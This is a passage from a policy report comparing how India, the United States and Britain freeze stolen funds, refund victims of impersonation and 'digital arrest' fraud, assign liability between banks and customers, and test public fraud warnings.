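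FinCEN (2026) still mentions 72 hours, but as the period in which it is most likely to succeed in freezing stolen money, not as a cut-off. It acts only on referrals from law enforcement, so it asks victims to report to the FBI or the Secret Service.

### What share of the money each system freezes

The FBI reports a 58% "success rate" for the Kill Chain in 2025, which the table breaks down. The amount at stake in international cases is the FBI's total minus its domestic figure.

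| Kill Chain cases in 2025 | Number | Money at stake | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833.0m | $507.0m | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331.0m | $172.0m | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,163.9m | $679.0m | 58% |
| Victims aged 60 or over (included above) | 642 | $65.4m | $32.9m | 50% |

These are good results for the victims whose cases the team took up, but it took up only about one complaint in 260. It selects complaints that are complete and meet its criteria, and these are probably also the ones where a freeze is most likely to succeed. The $679 million is about 3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses reported to the FBI.

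Older victims do especially badly on this measure. People aged 60 or over reported losing $7.7 billion, more than a third of the total, and the Kill Chain froze 0.4% of it. Organisations in critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and local government, had $146.6 million frozen, more than four times the amount frozen for older victims. Unlike a pensioner under an impostor's control, a company that has paid a false invoice may find out when the real supplier asks for its money, and it has accounts staff who can put together a complete complaint.

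India's figures need more care because the totals for money saved and money lost cover different periods. The Home Ministry's running total of money saved through the 1930 system was ₹8,189 crore at the end of 2025 and ₹11,158 crore by the end of June 2026. Indians lost ₹52,976 crore to cyber fraud over six years, according to *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (Sharma, 2026), a report on a June 2026 meeting of India's human rights commission.

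The loss figure seems to cover losses only up to around the end of 2025, although the commission's chairman gave it six months later. Rediff's *Rs 54,000 cr digital fraud is 'dacoity', SC tells Centre to act* (2026) reports that a judge at a February hearing cited a Home Ministry figure of more than ₹52,000 crore for April 2021 to November 2025. Indians reported losing nearly ₹23,000 crore in 2025 alone, so a total up to June 2026 would be much higher.

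| Money saved | Losses | Rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹8,189 crore, to December 2025 | ₹52,976 crore over six years | 15% | The closest match of periods |
| ₹11,158 crore, to June 2026 | ₹52,976 crore over six years | 21% | Too high, because the savings cover about six more months than the losses |
| ₹2,969 crore, added from January to June 2026 | ₹11,466 crore, half of 2025's losses | 26% | A guess, which assumes that losses continued at the 2025 rate |

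The best estimate of India's long-run rate is therefore about 15%, against 3% in the US. India's rate may well have improved recently. A reply to Parliament reprinted by FinTech BizNews in 2025 gave the savings as ₹5,489 crore, roughly double the total about a year earlier. Some of that rise may come from banks joining the platform or from larger losses to pursue.

The gap between 15% and 3% probably overstates India's advantage. The FBI's total leaves out transfers that American banks recall without its help. Cryptocurrency, which the Kill Chain can rarely reach, was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, and excluding those losses raises the American rate to about 7%. Still, India's system has the clear advantage that victims with small losses can use it. The ₹5,489 crore came from 17.82 lakh complaints, an average of about ₹31,000 ($350) each, while the Kill Chain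 froze an average of $174,000 per case.

RBI's data can't settle the comparison. RBI told the finance ministry that it keeps no details of the amounts frozen, recovered and refunded to victims. The ministry's reply does include a table of frauds that banks reported, in which loan fraud is by far the largest item. For the year to March 2026, the table lists ₹35.85 crore in card and internet fraud and ₹10.11 crore recovered, or 28%. But RBI's own figure for digital payment fraud in 2025 is more than 600 times the ₹35.85 crore, so the table must leave out nearly all the cases that victims report to the 1930 helpline.

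None of these rates is specific to impersonation fraud. The nearest figure comes from FinCEN, which helped stop $33.9 million from phone scams between January 2025 and April 2026. That is far less than the $2.9 billion Americans reported losing to government impostors and fake support staff in 2025 alone.

### Why cryptocurrency and cash defeat both systems

A hold works only if a company has the money and can refuse to release it. A criminal who keeps cryptocurrency in a private wallet doesn't depend on any such company, because whoever has the wallet's secret key can move the coins. No bank can reverse the transfer.

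Investigators can often trace stolen cryptocurrency because most cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly. FinCEN asks banks to include wallet addresses and transaction codes in their reports if they have them. But police can't freeze the money just because they know which wallet holds it. If the criminal sends the coins to an exchange to sell them, the exchange can freeze the account, much as a bank can. The companies that issue some dollar-linked coins can also freeze those coins. In either case, the request has to arrive before the criminal moves the coins again, and the company may be in a country where American or Indian police have little influence.

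When a victim wires money to an exchange and then buys coins, a freeze could work for a short time before the purchase. But the bank may see only a customer paying into her own account at the exchange, and a victim coached by the scammer won't report it until later. A crypto kiosk doesn't allow even that short time, because the coins go straight to the criminal's wallet.

Once a mule account's owner has withdrawn the money in cash, the bank has nothing left to freeze, though police may still arrest the owner. Gangs that send couriers don't use a receiving account, so the Kill Chain can't help their victims.

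Faster freezing could push criminals towards payments that banks can't freeze. A rising success rate for bank freezes would be less impressive if they were using banks only for sums they could afford to lose.

### From a hold to a refund

A hold keeps the money in an account the criminal owns or has used. Before it can be returned, someone must decide who owns it. According to Free Press Journal, Indian victims can apply online for its return through the Home Ministry's Money Restoration Module, but only if they reported the fraud promptly, they have the acknowledgement number, and a bank has held some of their money.

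The module's *User Manual* sets out the steps:

1. The bank reports whether it can match the held money to a particular victim.
2. The victim logs in with the acknowledgement number and a one-time password, sees how much each bank could return, uploads a tax card and names an account for the refund.
3. The investigating officer examines the request. If the amount is below ₹50,000 (about $570), the officer can send the bank a notice once the victim has signed an indemnity bond, a promise to cover the loss if the refund proves wrong.
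4. Above ₹50,000, the victim also needs a First Information Report (FIR), the document with which Indian police formally open a case, and a court order.
5. The bank follows the officer's directions.

If the bank can't tell whose money it holds, the victims share it in proportion to their losses. Suppose an account holds ₹3 lakh after receiving ₹6 lakh from one victim and ₹3 lakh from another. The first would get ₹2 lakh and the second ₹1 lakh. The rule is probably fair, though a victim who reports after the bank has paid out may find nothing left.

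The ₹50,000 limit puts most digital arrest victims on the slower route. A victim who, like Arya, waits weeks for the police to register a case must then go to court. The extra steps serve a purpose, because a large refund to the wrong person does more harm than a small one, and the account holder may dispute the claim. But they also make victims with larger losses wait longer.

By August 2026 the authorities had restored ₹18.05 crore (about $2 million) in 36,290 cases, according to a Supreme Court order described in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* (2026). The average refund was just under ₹5,000, so most of these cases must have been small. The Sachdevas' loss was equal to a seventeenth of the total restored.

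The refunds come to less than 0.2% of the ₹11,158 crore that the Home Ministry counts as saved. The module is new, and its refunds don't include money that victims get back by going directly to a court. Nobody publishes a national total that includes those refunds. But "saved" can't mean that victims have their money back, because it can include money that has been on hold for a year.

The American figures have a similar problem. In its account of the domestic process, the FBI calls the 61% of money it froze a "recovery rate", but the figure counts frozen money whether or not the victim later received it. Frozen money is returned through the banks' recall procedures or the courts. In the Oregon case, federal prosecutors filed a forfeiture action, in which a court can transfer criminal proceeds to the government.

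FinCEN reports the money it helps stop separately from the money victims recover. Since 2015 it has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover more than $1 billion for 5,790 victims. From 20 January 2025 to April 2026 it helped stop $268.2 million, and victims recovered $157.3 million, or 59% of that amount. Some of the rest may still depend on foreign court decisions. FinCEN's figures overlap with the FBI's international cases, so the two agencies' totals can't be added together.

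### The Supreme Court's orders on freezes and refunds

India's Supreme Court has done more than any regulator to connect these steps. The digital arrest case began with forged court orders, and by its second month the judges were asking how the stolen money had moved through the banks.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | The Court opens the case after the Sachdevas' letter |
| 1 December 2025 | It lets police freeze accounts without an FIR, and asks RBI why banks don't use AI to find mule accounts |
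| 2 January 2026 | Date of the Home Ministry's procedure for holds, refunds and complaints about frozen accounts |
| 9 February 2026 | The Court orders the ministry to apply that procedure nationwide |
| 4 August 2026 | It gives RBI four weeks to issue a procedure for mule accounts |
| 30 November 2026 | It gives banks 48 hours to carry out refund orders |

The Supreme Court of India's December order lets police and the CBI freeze an account if money in it appears traceable to a cybercrime that someone has already reported, "with or without FIR". A freeze no longer has to wait for police to register a case (an FIR), a wait that would have left a victim in Arya's position with no chance of a hold for 20 days. The Court also put the CBI in charge of investigating digital arrests and gave it a free hand to investigate bank staff involved in opening mule accounts.

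The Home Ministry's procedure, dated 2 January, governs what happens after a complaint, including how victims get refunds and how account holders can object. RBI had drafted a separate procedure on when banks should place temporary debit holds to stop mule accounts. Rediff reported that the Supreme Court of India had told the ministry to adopt RBI's procedure, but the Court's February order refers to the ministry's own. The Court also directed the High Courts to make sure that the authorities deciding these cases followed the ministry's procedure.

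RBI's procedure matters because it would cover accounts that nobody has complained about yet. A bank that freezes an account on its own suspicion risks a dispute with an innocent customer, but the money may be gone if it waits for a complaint. Clear rules would make it easier for banks to act early. RBI had a draft in February, but in August the Court was still ordering it to circulate a procedure.

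The August order also addressed the shortage of information about results. According to Mohanty (2026), in *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams*, the Court asked each state and bank for figures on complaints about frozen accounts, refund orders issued and completed, and money returned. The Court could use these figures to see whether money was stuck with the police, the magistrates or the banks.

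On 30 November the judges ordered banks to return money within 48 hours of receiving a release order from the police or a court. Victims had complained, Mohanty reported, that banks took weeks or months to act on these orders. Banks may now delay only for specific reasons, which they must send in writing to the authority that issued the order.

The 48-hour deadline should help victims who already have an order. It starts only once there is an order, so it doesn't speed up the police or the courts, which are likely to take longer than the bank when the loss is above ₹50,000. The exception could also become routine, because a bank worried about competing claims could give the same written reason every time unless the police and courts that receive these explanations challenge them.

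### Finding mule accounts before anyone complains

RBI's answer to the Court's question about AI is MuleHunter, a tool that looks for mule accounts. An account is an obvious candidate if, after years of inactivity, it receives payments from dozens of strangers and sends them on within minutes. If the bank finds such an account before a victim calls 1930, it can hold the money already there and refuse the next payment.

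The Court recorded that about 26 of 53 banks had adopted MuleHunter by February 2026, and that banks were also using their own AI tools. Because adoption is uneven, gangs can easily rent accounts at banks that don't look for mule accounts. Even a bank with excellent software can lose track of the money once it reaches another bank.

The tool also needs reliable examples of mule accounts to learn from. I4C has many in its Suspect Registry, and the Court pressed the two bodies to share data. RBI's Innovation Hub signed an agreement with I4C on 11 May 2026. If police have wrongly listed an account, though, the tool may learn from that mistake and flag similar accounts.

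Judging how well MuleHunter works requires the share of flagged accounts that turned out to be mule accounts and the share of known mule accounts that the tool missed. The number of banks using it doesn't show either. Many honest customers use their accounts a little like mules do. The treasurer of a housing society collects money from many people and quickly pays it to a builder, and a family may pass a relative's hospital money through one account.

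### Freezing the wrong person's account

Real businesses have faced problems like that of the phone shop in the earlier example. Kushwaha (2026), in *Problem With CFCFRMS*, describes a call for help from a partner in an architecture firm in the southern city of Kochi. The firm's bank had placed a hold of more than ₹13.5 lakh on two accounts without notice. The bank eventually explained that it was acting for the cyber police in Mumbai, following a complaint from a man in Gujarat. It gave the firm the investigating officer's contact details but did not cooperate further. The firm was left to sort out a dispute involving police in another state and a complainant in a third.

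Some banks have frozen far more than the disputed sum. In a case reported by LiveLaw, a businessman could not withdraw from his accounts because of a suspicious payment of ₹36,000. The Allahabad High Court, which covers the state of Uttar Pradesh, ordered his bank to reopen the account and hold only the ₹36,000. It also told all banks in the state to maintain a way for customers to complain about frozen accounts and to make the Home Ministry's complaint procedure easy to find.

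Holding only the disputed sum seems the right rule for an ordinary business that has received one bad payment. It protects the victim as well as a full freeze would, and the business can still pay its staff. A full freeze makes more sense for an account that exists only to receive stolen money, because it also stops the next victim's payment from leaving. But the bank often has to choose within minutes, before it knows which kind of account is involved.

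In December 2025, India's Supreme Court noted that the Kerala High Court and the Nagpur bench of the Bombay High Court had taken conflicting views on freezes. It asked the government to appeal in both cases so that the Court could settle the question, and allowed freezes to continue in the meantime. This protects victims, whose money can disappear in an hour, but innocent account holders can have their money frozen while the law is unsettled.

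The Home Ministry's procedure lets people with frozen accounts complain without going to court. By August 2026 the complaint system covered 1,23,590 branches of 69 banks, Bar and Bench reported. The Supreme Court told High Courts to make sure judges handling these cases knew about the complaint system, so that they could suggest it to account holders, who keep their right to sue. It also asked for faster decisions in freezing cases. The Court asked states and banks to report, among other things, how long complaints take and how often banks lift the hold, which the coverage figures don't show.

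In January 2026 a different Supreme Court bench agreed to consider a separate petition for uniform rules on freezing and unfreezing accounts, according to *SC agrees to take up plea for SOP* (2026). The petitioner wants every freeze to require a written order with reasons, and the account holder to be notified within 24 hours. The petition is still pending.

If the rule required reasons before the freeze, victims could lose money because criminals would have more time to move it while an officer wrote the order. A bank could avoid this by placing a short hold at once and requiring a written order within a day to continue it. Telling the account holder also carries some risk, since a real mule could warn the gang about an investigation. But a mule who tries to withdraw money will discover the hold anyway, and with notice the Kochi firm would have known whom to answer and what it had to prove.

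American freezes probably catch fewer innocent people, if only because the FBI makes just a few thousand domestic requests a year. They do still catch some, and in the Missouri case the person whose account the bank froze had also been deceived. The FBI's annual figures don't show how many freezes banks later lifted because the owner had done nothing wrong. India's much wider system helps people with losses that the FBI would rarely pursue, but it also puts many more ordinary accounts at risk of a mistaken hold.

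## Who bears the loss: banks or customers

When a freeze comes too late, either the customer or a bank bears the loss. Both countries decide which mainly by who made the payment. If a criminal made it without the customer's permission, it is unauthorised, and the bank often has to refund it. If a criminal tricked the customer into making it, it is an induced payment, and the customer usually bears the loss. This distinction suited a time when the main danger was a stolen card and customers almost always wanted the payments they made.

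### How American law draws the line

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer", meaning one that someone else initiated without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing the loss bears at most $50, and one who takes longer bears up to $500. Consumers can lose more only if they leave unauthorised transfers unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing them. The bank has the burden of proof, and carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise the customer's share.

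Suppose a caller posing as the bank's fraud desk tells an American customer that thieves are draining her account. If she reads out the passcode her bank has just texted her and the caller uses it to send $3,000 by Zelle, the transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, because the caller obtained the means of access by fraud. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in 2021 that the rule covers codes a customer was tricked into sharing. If the same lie leads her to send the $3,000 to a "safe account" herself, Regulation E gives her no right to a refund.

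An American couple in the Sachdevas' position would have no right to one either. The official commentary on Regulation E counts a forced withdrawal as unauthorised only at a cash machine, so the exception covers a robbery at gunpoint there but not threats from a false police officer on a video call. The Act also excludes most bank wires, which a victim with large savings might well use.

Since 2023 Zelle's own rules have required banks to refund victims of some impostor scams, which goes beyond Regulation E. But the network can change these rules, and customers can't easily check whether they qualify. The bank also makes the first decision about whether a payment must be refunded. A US Senate subcommittee reported in July 2024 that the share of disputed Zelle transactions refunded by Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had fallen from 62% in 2019 to 38% in 2023. These figures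 don't show how many of the refused customers had a legal right to a refund.

### The Zelle lawsuits and the bill in Congress

In December 2024 the CFPB sued those three banks and Early Warning Services, the company that runs Zelle. It alleged that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over the network's seven years, that the banks had failed to investigate complaints properly, and that weak safeguards had let known fraudsters move from one bank to another. The case could have made banks indirectly responsible for induced payments by treating poor fraud prevention as an unfair practice. No court ruled on that argument. In March 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again.

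New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services, which runs Zelle, in state court in August 2025. The state alleges that scammers stole more than $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023, and that the company drew up basic safeguards in 2019 but didn't adopt them for years. The company denies the claims. Because the state sued under its own law, its case can continue even though the CFPB dropped its own suit. A win for the state could bring refunds and stronger safeguards, but it wouldn't change Regulation E.

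Only Congress can change how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act itself divides losses between banks and customers. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in August 2024, would have extended coverage to bank wires and to payments that customers are tricked into making, and would have split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

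### India's revised liability rules

On 24 June 2026 RBI issued seven parallel sets of directions, one for each type of bank, which apply from 1 January 2027 (RBI, 2026). They replace rules that dealt only with unauthorised payments. The new directions cover any "fraudulent electronic banking transaction", which includes payments made by a third party with credentials obtained by fraud and payments the customer approved "under coercion or duress".

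The second part closely describes a digital arrest, but it fits the fake bank call less well, because that caller poses as a protector and may never threaten anyone. Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), a law firm's guide, reads the new definition more broadly, as recognising social engineering and impersonation in general. A bank that wanted to refuse a claim would probably prefer the narrower reading.

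Even when a case falls within the definition, a refund depends on whose failure caused the loss, according to the rules quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Provide shadow reversal in 5 days for credit card frauds* (2026).

| Cause of the loss | Who bears it from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Negligence or deficiency by the bank | The bank, even if the customer never reported the fraud |
| Failure elsewhere in the payment chain, reported within five calendar days | Not the customer, who gets a full reversal |
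| The same failure, reported later | Depends on the bank's own policy |
| Negligence by the customer | The customer, apart from any small-loss compensation |
| Any unauthorised payment after the customer has reported the fraud | The bank |

A failure elsewhere in the payment chain could be a phone company giving a criminal a duplicate of the customer's SIM card, or a fault at a payment app. The gang isn't part of that chain, so a couple in the Sachdevas' position would have trouble getting a refund on this ground. Their bank wouldn't be negligent under RBI's definition if it had sent its alerts and kept its systems running. Economic Laws Practice reads the directions as making customers liable only when the bank proves they were negligent, which would put the loss on the bank when neither was at fault. But the rules it describes provide a full reversal only when the bank was negligent or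 the failure was elsewhere in the chain. Courts or RBI will have to settle who bears the loss when a coerced customer did nothing careless.

Customer negligence includes sharing a PIN or one-time password, installing a malicious app, reporting late, and ignoring a specific and clear warning that a payment is probably fraudulent. The last could matter most in impersonation fraud. A bank could show a clear warning to a victim being coached by a scammer, let the payment through, and then cite the warning to refuse a refund. That would give banks more reason to improve their warnings than to stop payments. The effect will depend largely on whether RBI considers a warning "ignored" when the victim believes that disobeying the scammer means prison.

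India and the United States also differ most in how they treat careless customers. The American customer who read out her passcode gets her money back, while an Indian customer who did the same could have to bear the loss. Shweta Arya's liability would depend on how the criminals got control of her phone. If she had installed an app on their instructions, the bank could call that negligence, even though the criminals made every payment.

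Indian courts have nonetheless been willing to make banks prove that the customer was at fault. In a 2026 case that Economic Laws Practice describes, the Bombay High Court told HDFC Bank to repay about ₹38 lakh (roughly $43,000) to a customer whose phone number criminals had taken over, because proof that the bank had generated a one-time password was not enough to show that the customer was at fault. The Rajasthan High Court upheld a refund of ₹38.93 lakh by IDBI Bank in 2025 for a similar reason. Both cases concerned unauthorised transfers, so they offer less help to customers who entered the payment details themselves. Both were also decided under the older rules, which already put the burden of proof on banks. The change in June was to specify how banks must handle each complaint, including classifying it and deciding it within 45 days, or 60 for cross-border payments.

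A customer who disputes a credit card payment will also get provisional credit within five days. The equivalent protection doesn't cover transfers from a bank account, which is how the Sachdevas paid.

### Compensation for small losses

RBI's most unusual step is a scheme that compensates victims even when their bank did nothing wrong. An individual who loses up to ₹50,000 (about $570) to a fraudulent transaction can receive 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. Customers can claim only once in their lifetime, and they must report the fraud within five calendar days to their bank and to either the national cybercrime portal or the 1930 helpline.

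A victim who loses ₹20,000 and recovers none of it would get ₹17,000. A victim who loses ₹40,000 or ₹50,000 would get ₹25,000, but one who loses ₹51,000 would get nothing. This cutoff could tempt a victim with several fraudulent payments to report only some of them, which would make it harder for police to trace the money.

The scheme does little for victims of digital arrests. India's cybercrime portal received 21,928 complaints about them in the first eight months of 2026, involving more than ₹647 crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). The average per complaint is about ₹2.95 lakh, nearly six times the limit. Some victims will have lost far less, but those whom callers hold for more than five days could miss the deadline for reporting their first payments. Arya was held for eight days and the Sachdevas for 13.

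The scheme will also put little pressure on banks. For losses below ₹29,412, where the victim gets the full 85%, RBI bears 65% of the loss, and the customer's bank and the bank that received the money share the other 20%. On a loss of ₹20,000, the two banks would pay ₹4,000 between them. The scheme lasts one year. When RBI proposed it in March, it said it would review the arrangement after that year, aiming to raise the banks' share and cut or end its own, according to Lokmat Times' *RBI issues draft review framework to safeguard fraudulent digital transactions* (2026).

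### What the Supreme Court has and hasn't ordered

The judges hearing the digital arrest case want banks to pay much more. On 29 October 2026 they wrote in an order that RBI's measures "must mandate" compensation of "not less than the amount lost by the customer" where a bank's due-diligence failure caused the fraud. The New Indian Express' *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established* (2026) also quoted the Chief Justice as saying that without a "penal direction" banks would "never mend their ways".

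Debby Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Says Banks Must Compensate Cyber Fraud Victims*, reported that the bench favoured "strict liability". In law, that term ordinarily means paying regardless of fault, but the order calls for compensation only if an investigation finds that the bank failed in its duty. Several headlines from that day gave the impression that banks already had to pay. The court's statements and the RBI's proposals have very different legal force.

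| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | RBI's revised liability directions | Binding on banks from 1 January 2027 |
| 29 October | Order on compensation by negligent banks | A written direction on what RBI's rules must contain; it doesn't order any bank to pay |
| 29 October | Chief Justice's comments on penalties | Oral remarks, not binding |
| 23 November | RBI's draft widening "bank negligence" | Proposal, intended to apply from 1 July 2027 |
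| 30 November | 48-hour deadline for refund orders | Binding, but only for money already frozen |
| 30 November | Suspicious-transaction and velocity checks in the liability rules | The Court asked RBI to consider them |
| 30 November | Unified compensation framework, in the government's sixth status report | Under consideration, Mohanty reported |

The Court and RBI differ mainly over what counts as negligence. RBI already requires a negligent bank to refund the customer in full. Its November draft would extend negligence to collusion by bank staff and to failures such as not blocking a payment channel after repeated failed logins or not applying limits the customer had set. The list in the Business Standard editorial doesn't include failing to notice that a pensioner was suddenly emptying her account, though the judges keep returning to this failure and it is the most relevant to a digital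 arrest. If RBI accepts the Court's request of 30 November, a bank that missed such a pattern could owe the customer the whole sum. Otherwise the wider definition will mainly help people whose bank's systems failed or let a criminal in.

### The argument over making banks pay

Banks are better placed than customers to recognise a fraud. A customer usually faces a digital arrest scam only once, whereas a large bank sees thousands of payments to new payees and can compare them. The receiving bank can also look for signs of a mule account. If neither the sending nor the receiving bank pays for the fraud, neither has much financial reason to act on what it sees. Banks can also spread the cost over millions of customers, while a retired couple may lose everything they have.

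A bank has more reason to check a suspicious payment if it must cover the loss. Suppose its software estimates a 5% chance that a transfer of ₹10 lakh is fraudulent, and phoning the customer and checking properly would cost ₹500. A fully liable bank would make the call to avoid an expected loss of ₹50,000, while a bank with no liability would save ₹500 by letting the payment through.

The same example supports one of the main objections to full liability. At a 5% chance of fraud, 19 out of 20 customers whom the bank stops are making a genuine payment. A fully liable bank would save money by checking any ₹10 lakh transfer with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being fraudulent. The bank counts the ₹500 it spends on a check but not the cost to a customer who misses the deadline for a house deposit. Full liability could lead to too many blocked payments, while no liability leads to too few.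 Banks could also close the accounts of people who look likely to become victims or money mules.

Critics also expect customers to become careless if they know they will be refunded. This seems a weak objection to refunds for digital arrests, since few people would put up with days of fear because their money was insured. It is more persuasive for investment and shopping scams, where a customer might take a chance on a suspicious bargain. False claims are a more serious worry, because two people could arrange a payment, report it as fraud and share the refund, and the bank would find it hard to prove that there was no scam call.

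Another complaint is that banks would pay for failures by the phone companies and messaging apps that carried the impostor's call. India's rules treat such failures as a separate category, but the customer still claims against the bank.

### Britain's mandatory refunds

Unlike India and the United States, Britain requires banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of induced payments ("authorised push payment" fraud in British terms). The Payment Systems Regulator's rule took effect on 7 October 2024 and covers transfers between British accounts over Faster Payments, the main instant payment network. A parallel rule covers high-value CHAPS transfers. Victims can claim up to £85,000 (about $113,000) within 13 months of the last payment. The Sachdevas lost slightly more than that, so in Britain they would probably have got most of their money back.

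Britain's rules address several of the objections. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the firm that opened the mule account has a reason to check it more carefully. A firm can deduct up to £100 from each claim, which discourages trivial ones. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by recklessly ignoring a specific warning, but it must prove the negligence, and the exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. Firms must normally refund customers within five business days, but can take up to 35 if they need to investigate. RBI's "negligence" is easier for a bank to prove than Britain's "gross negligence", and RBI has published no exemption for vulnerable people.

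Before October 2024, most large UK banks followed a voluntary code, and refund rates varied widely. In 2022, TSB refunded 91% of its customers' losses by value, while Allied Irish Bank refunded 10%. The totals below come from the trade body UK Finance.

| Period | Refund rule | Reported losses | Change in cases | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Voluntary code | £459.7m | | 62% |
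| 2024 | Voluntary until 7 October | £450.7m (down 2%) | Down 20% | 59% |
| First half of 2025 | Mandatory | £257.5m (up 12% on a year earlier) | Down 8% | See below |

The regulator reported that firms returned £112 million in the mandatory scheme's first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered. This is much higher than 59%, but the two rates measure different things. The losses covered by the scheme came to about £127 million, or £14 million a month, while UK Finance was counting about £43 million a month in early 2025. The scheme seems to have reached only about a third of reported losses at that stage. Some of the rest involved payments made before October 2024, which the new rule doesn't cover. The rule also excludes payments sent abroad and money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency exchange accounts before losing it there.

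Cases fell both before and after the rule began, which doesn't support the prediction that refunds would cause a surge in careless payments or false claims. In the rule's first three months, firms rejected only about 2% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care. That suggests most victims weren't reckless, though firms may also have decided that gross negligence was too hard to prove. The figures don't distinguish successful false claims from genuine ones, so they can't rule out some abuse.

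The figures also do not show that liability reduced fraud. Most of the 20% fall in cases in 2024 came before the rule took effect, although banks knew it was coming and may have prepared early. Losses rose in the first half of 2025, largely because of investment scams. Criminals may have moved to bigger thefts or to payments outside the scheme, or the rise may be unrelated to refunds. The figures omit how many genuine payments banks delayed or refused, so the objection that liability leads banks to block too many payments remains untested.

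The British results are better evidence of what happens to victims than of how much fraud a liability rule prevents. Even so, a similar rule could change banks' behaviour more in India and the United States, where refunds are much lower than the roughly 60% of losses that British banks were already refunding when their rule took effect. It would also cost the banks far more. Britain limits the cost of each claim with an £85,000 cap, and RBI could set a lower cap that still covered the average digital arrest loss several times over.

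## Public campaigns and direct warnings to victims

Under RBI's new liability rules, a customer who ignores a specific fraud warning may lose the right to a refund, so it matters whether warnings work. Public campaigns are meant to reach everyone before a scammer calls. Training lets people practise on examples, and direct warnings go to people who are already sending money to a criminal. Both countries rely heavily on public campaigns, but a Danish test of a mass warning found no effect, and it was one of the few tests to use real fraud cases.

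### Mass campaigns

India's best-known warning came from Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who played a recording of a digital arrest call on his monthly radio programme on 27 October 2024. He explained that Indian law has no such procedure and told listeners to stop, think and take action. Phone companies later played recorded warnings to callers before connecting them, and I4C posts warnings on social media under the name CyberDost. RBI has run campaigns with the film star Amitabh Bachchan and during Indian Premier League cricket, according to Indian Weekender's *Digital fraud costs Indians $2.5bn in 2025*.

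PIB's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025) also lists campaigns through newspapers and metro announcements, awareness weeks and a handbook for teenagers. It reports that police officers had earned more than 82,704 certificates in cybercrime investigation, but gives no audience figures for the campaigns and no measure of whether they changed behaviour.

More organisations run campaigns in the United States than in India. In a typical alert, the FTC advises people who get a text about an unpaid toll to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real. Coinspeaker's *FBI Saves $285M From Crypto Scammers in a Year-Long Crackdown* reported that the FBI's slogan is "Take a Beat", meaning pause before acting. AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, publishes warnings and runs a fraud helpline. The American Bankers Association's "Banks Never Ask That" campaign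 teaches customers to recognise requests a real bank would never make, such as asking for a PIN.

These US campaigns are no better measured than India's. In describing its testimony to Congress, the FTC reports 40 enforcement actions and more than $1.8 billion in redress for the 2025 financial year, but for its education work it lists only the formats.

A national broadcast is hard to evaluate because it leaves no comparison group. India's phone companies could have created one by playing the recorded warning in some states a few months before others. Even then, the number of complaints would be a poor guide, because the campaigns also tell people how to complain, so a successful campaign could increase recorded fraud. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, cite a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that raised awareness and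 led more people to report fraud.

Jensen and colleagues avoided these problems by using a bank's records. In September 2020 Spar Nord, a Danish bank, sent a message through its online banking portal, mainly to customers over 40. It warned of callers posing as the bank, the police or the tax authorities, and told customers to hang up if anyone asked for their login code. The researchers compared 247 customers who suffered fraud in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 who did not. They checked whether fraud among the over-40s changed differently from fraud among younger customers, and whether customers just over 40 suffered less fraud than those just under.

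Neither comparison showed a significant effect, and the over-40s' share of fraud cases rose sharply after the message. The warning was relevant to the threat, since 149 of the 247 cases were phone scams. With so few cases, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, and some customers probably never opened the message. Months of recorded warnings in India gave people much more exposure than the Danish message did, so the Danish result doesn't prove that the Indian warnings failed.

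*Scammed by design* (2026), by MicroSave, a consultancy that works on financial services for low-income customers, argues that campaigns are based on a mistake. It says people fall for fraud because criminals manipulate them at a vulnerable moment, and more information doesn't help. MicroSave designs training programmes, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its own research in India, Bangladesh and Kenya suggests that information matters after a fraud, since more than 60% of respondents didn't know what to do then. A campaign that only got people to call 1930 within the hour could still save a lot of money.

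### Spotting a fake or remembering a rule

Much public advice tells people how to recognise a fake. In WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, FBI agent David Paniwozik suggests checking investment websites for grammatical errors, dead links or missing contact details, but a criminal with a chatbot can now fix all of these in minutes. Advice to listen for an unnatural voice is also unreliable. In an experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised only 61% of clones, even though they were calm and knew that some clips were fake.

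Warnings about what real institutions never do should remain useful as impersonations improve. Indian police do not arrest people by video call, however convincing the uniform, voice or face on the screen. The FTC ends its press releases with a similar rule, that it "will never demand money, make threats, tell you to transfer money" or promise a prize. This rules out both threats of prison and requests to move money to a "safe account."

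Criminals who know that people have heard of digital arrests can still call the scam something else, such as "online verification". Institutions also have to follow their own rules. A bank that phones customers and asks them security questions teaches them to answer a scammer's. The FBI now makes unexpected calls to warn people, so it can't promise never to make them. It can only promise that its agents won't ask for money.

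The Danish message clearly told people to hang up if asked for a code, but it made no measurable difference. An anti-fraud expert at the bank told Jensen and colleagues that there was "something weird" about the police or a bank telling people not to trust calls from the police or a bank. People who trust such a warning also trust the police, and they may forget it when a fake officer calls.

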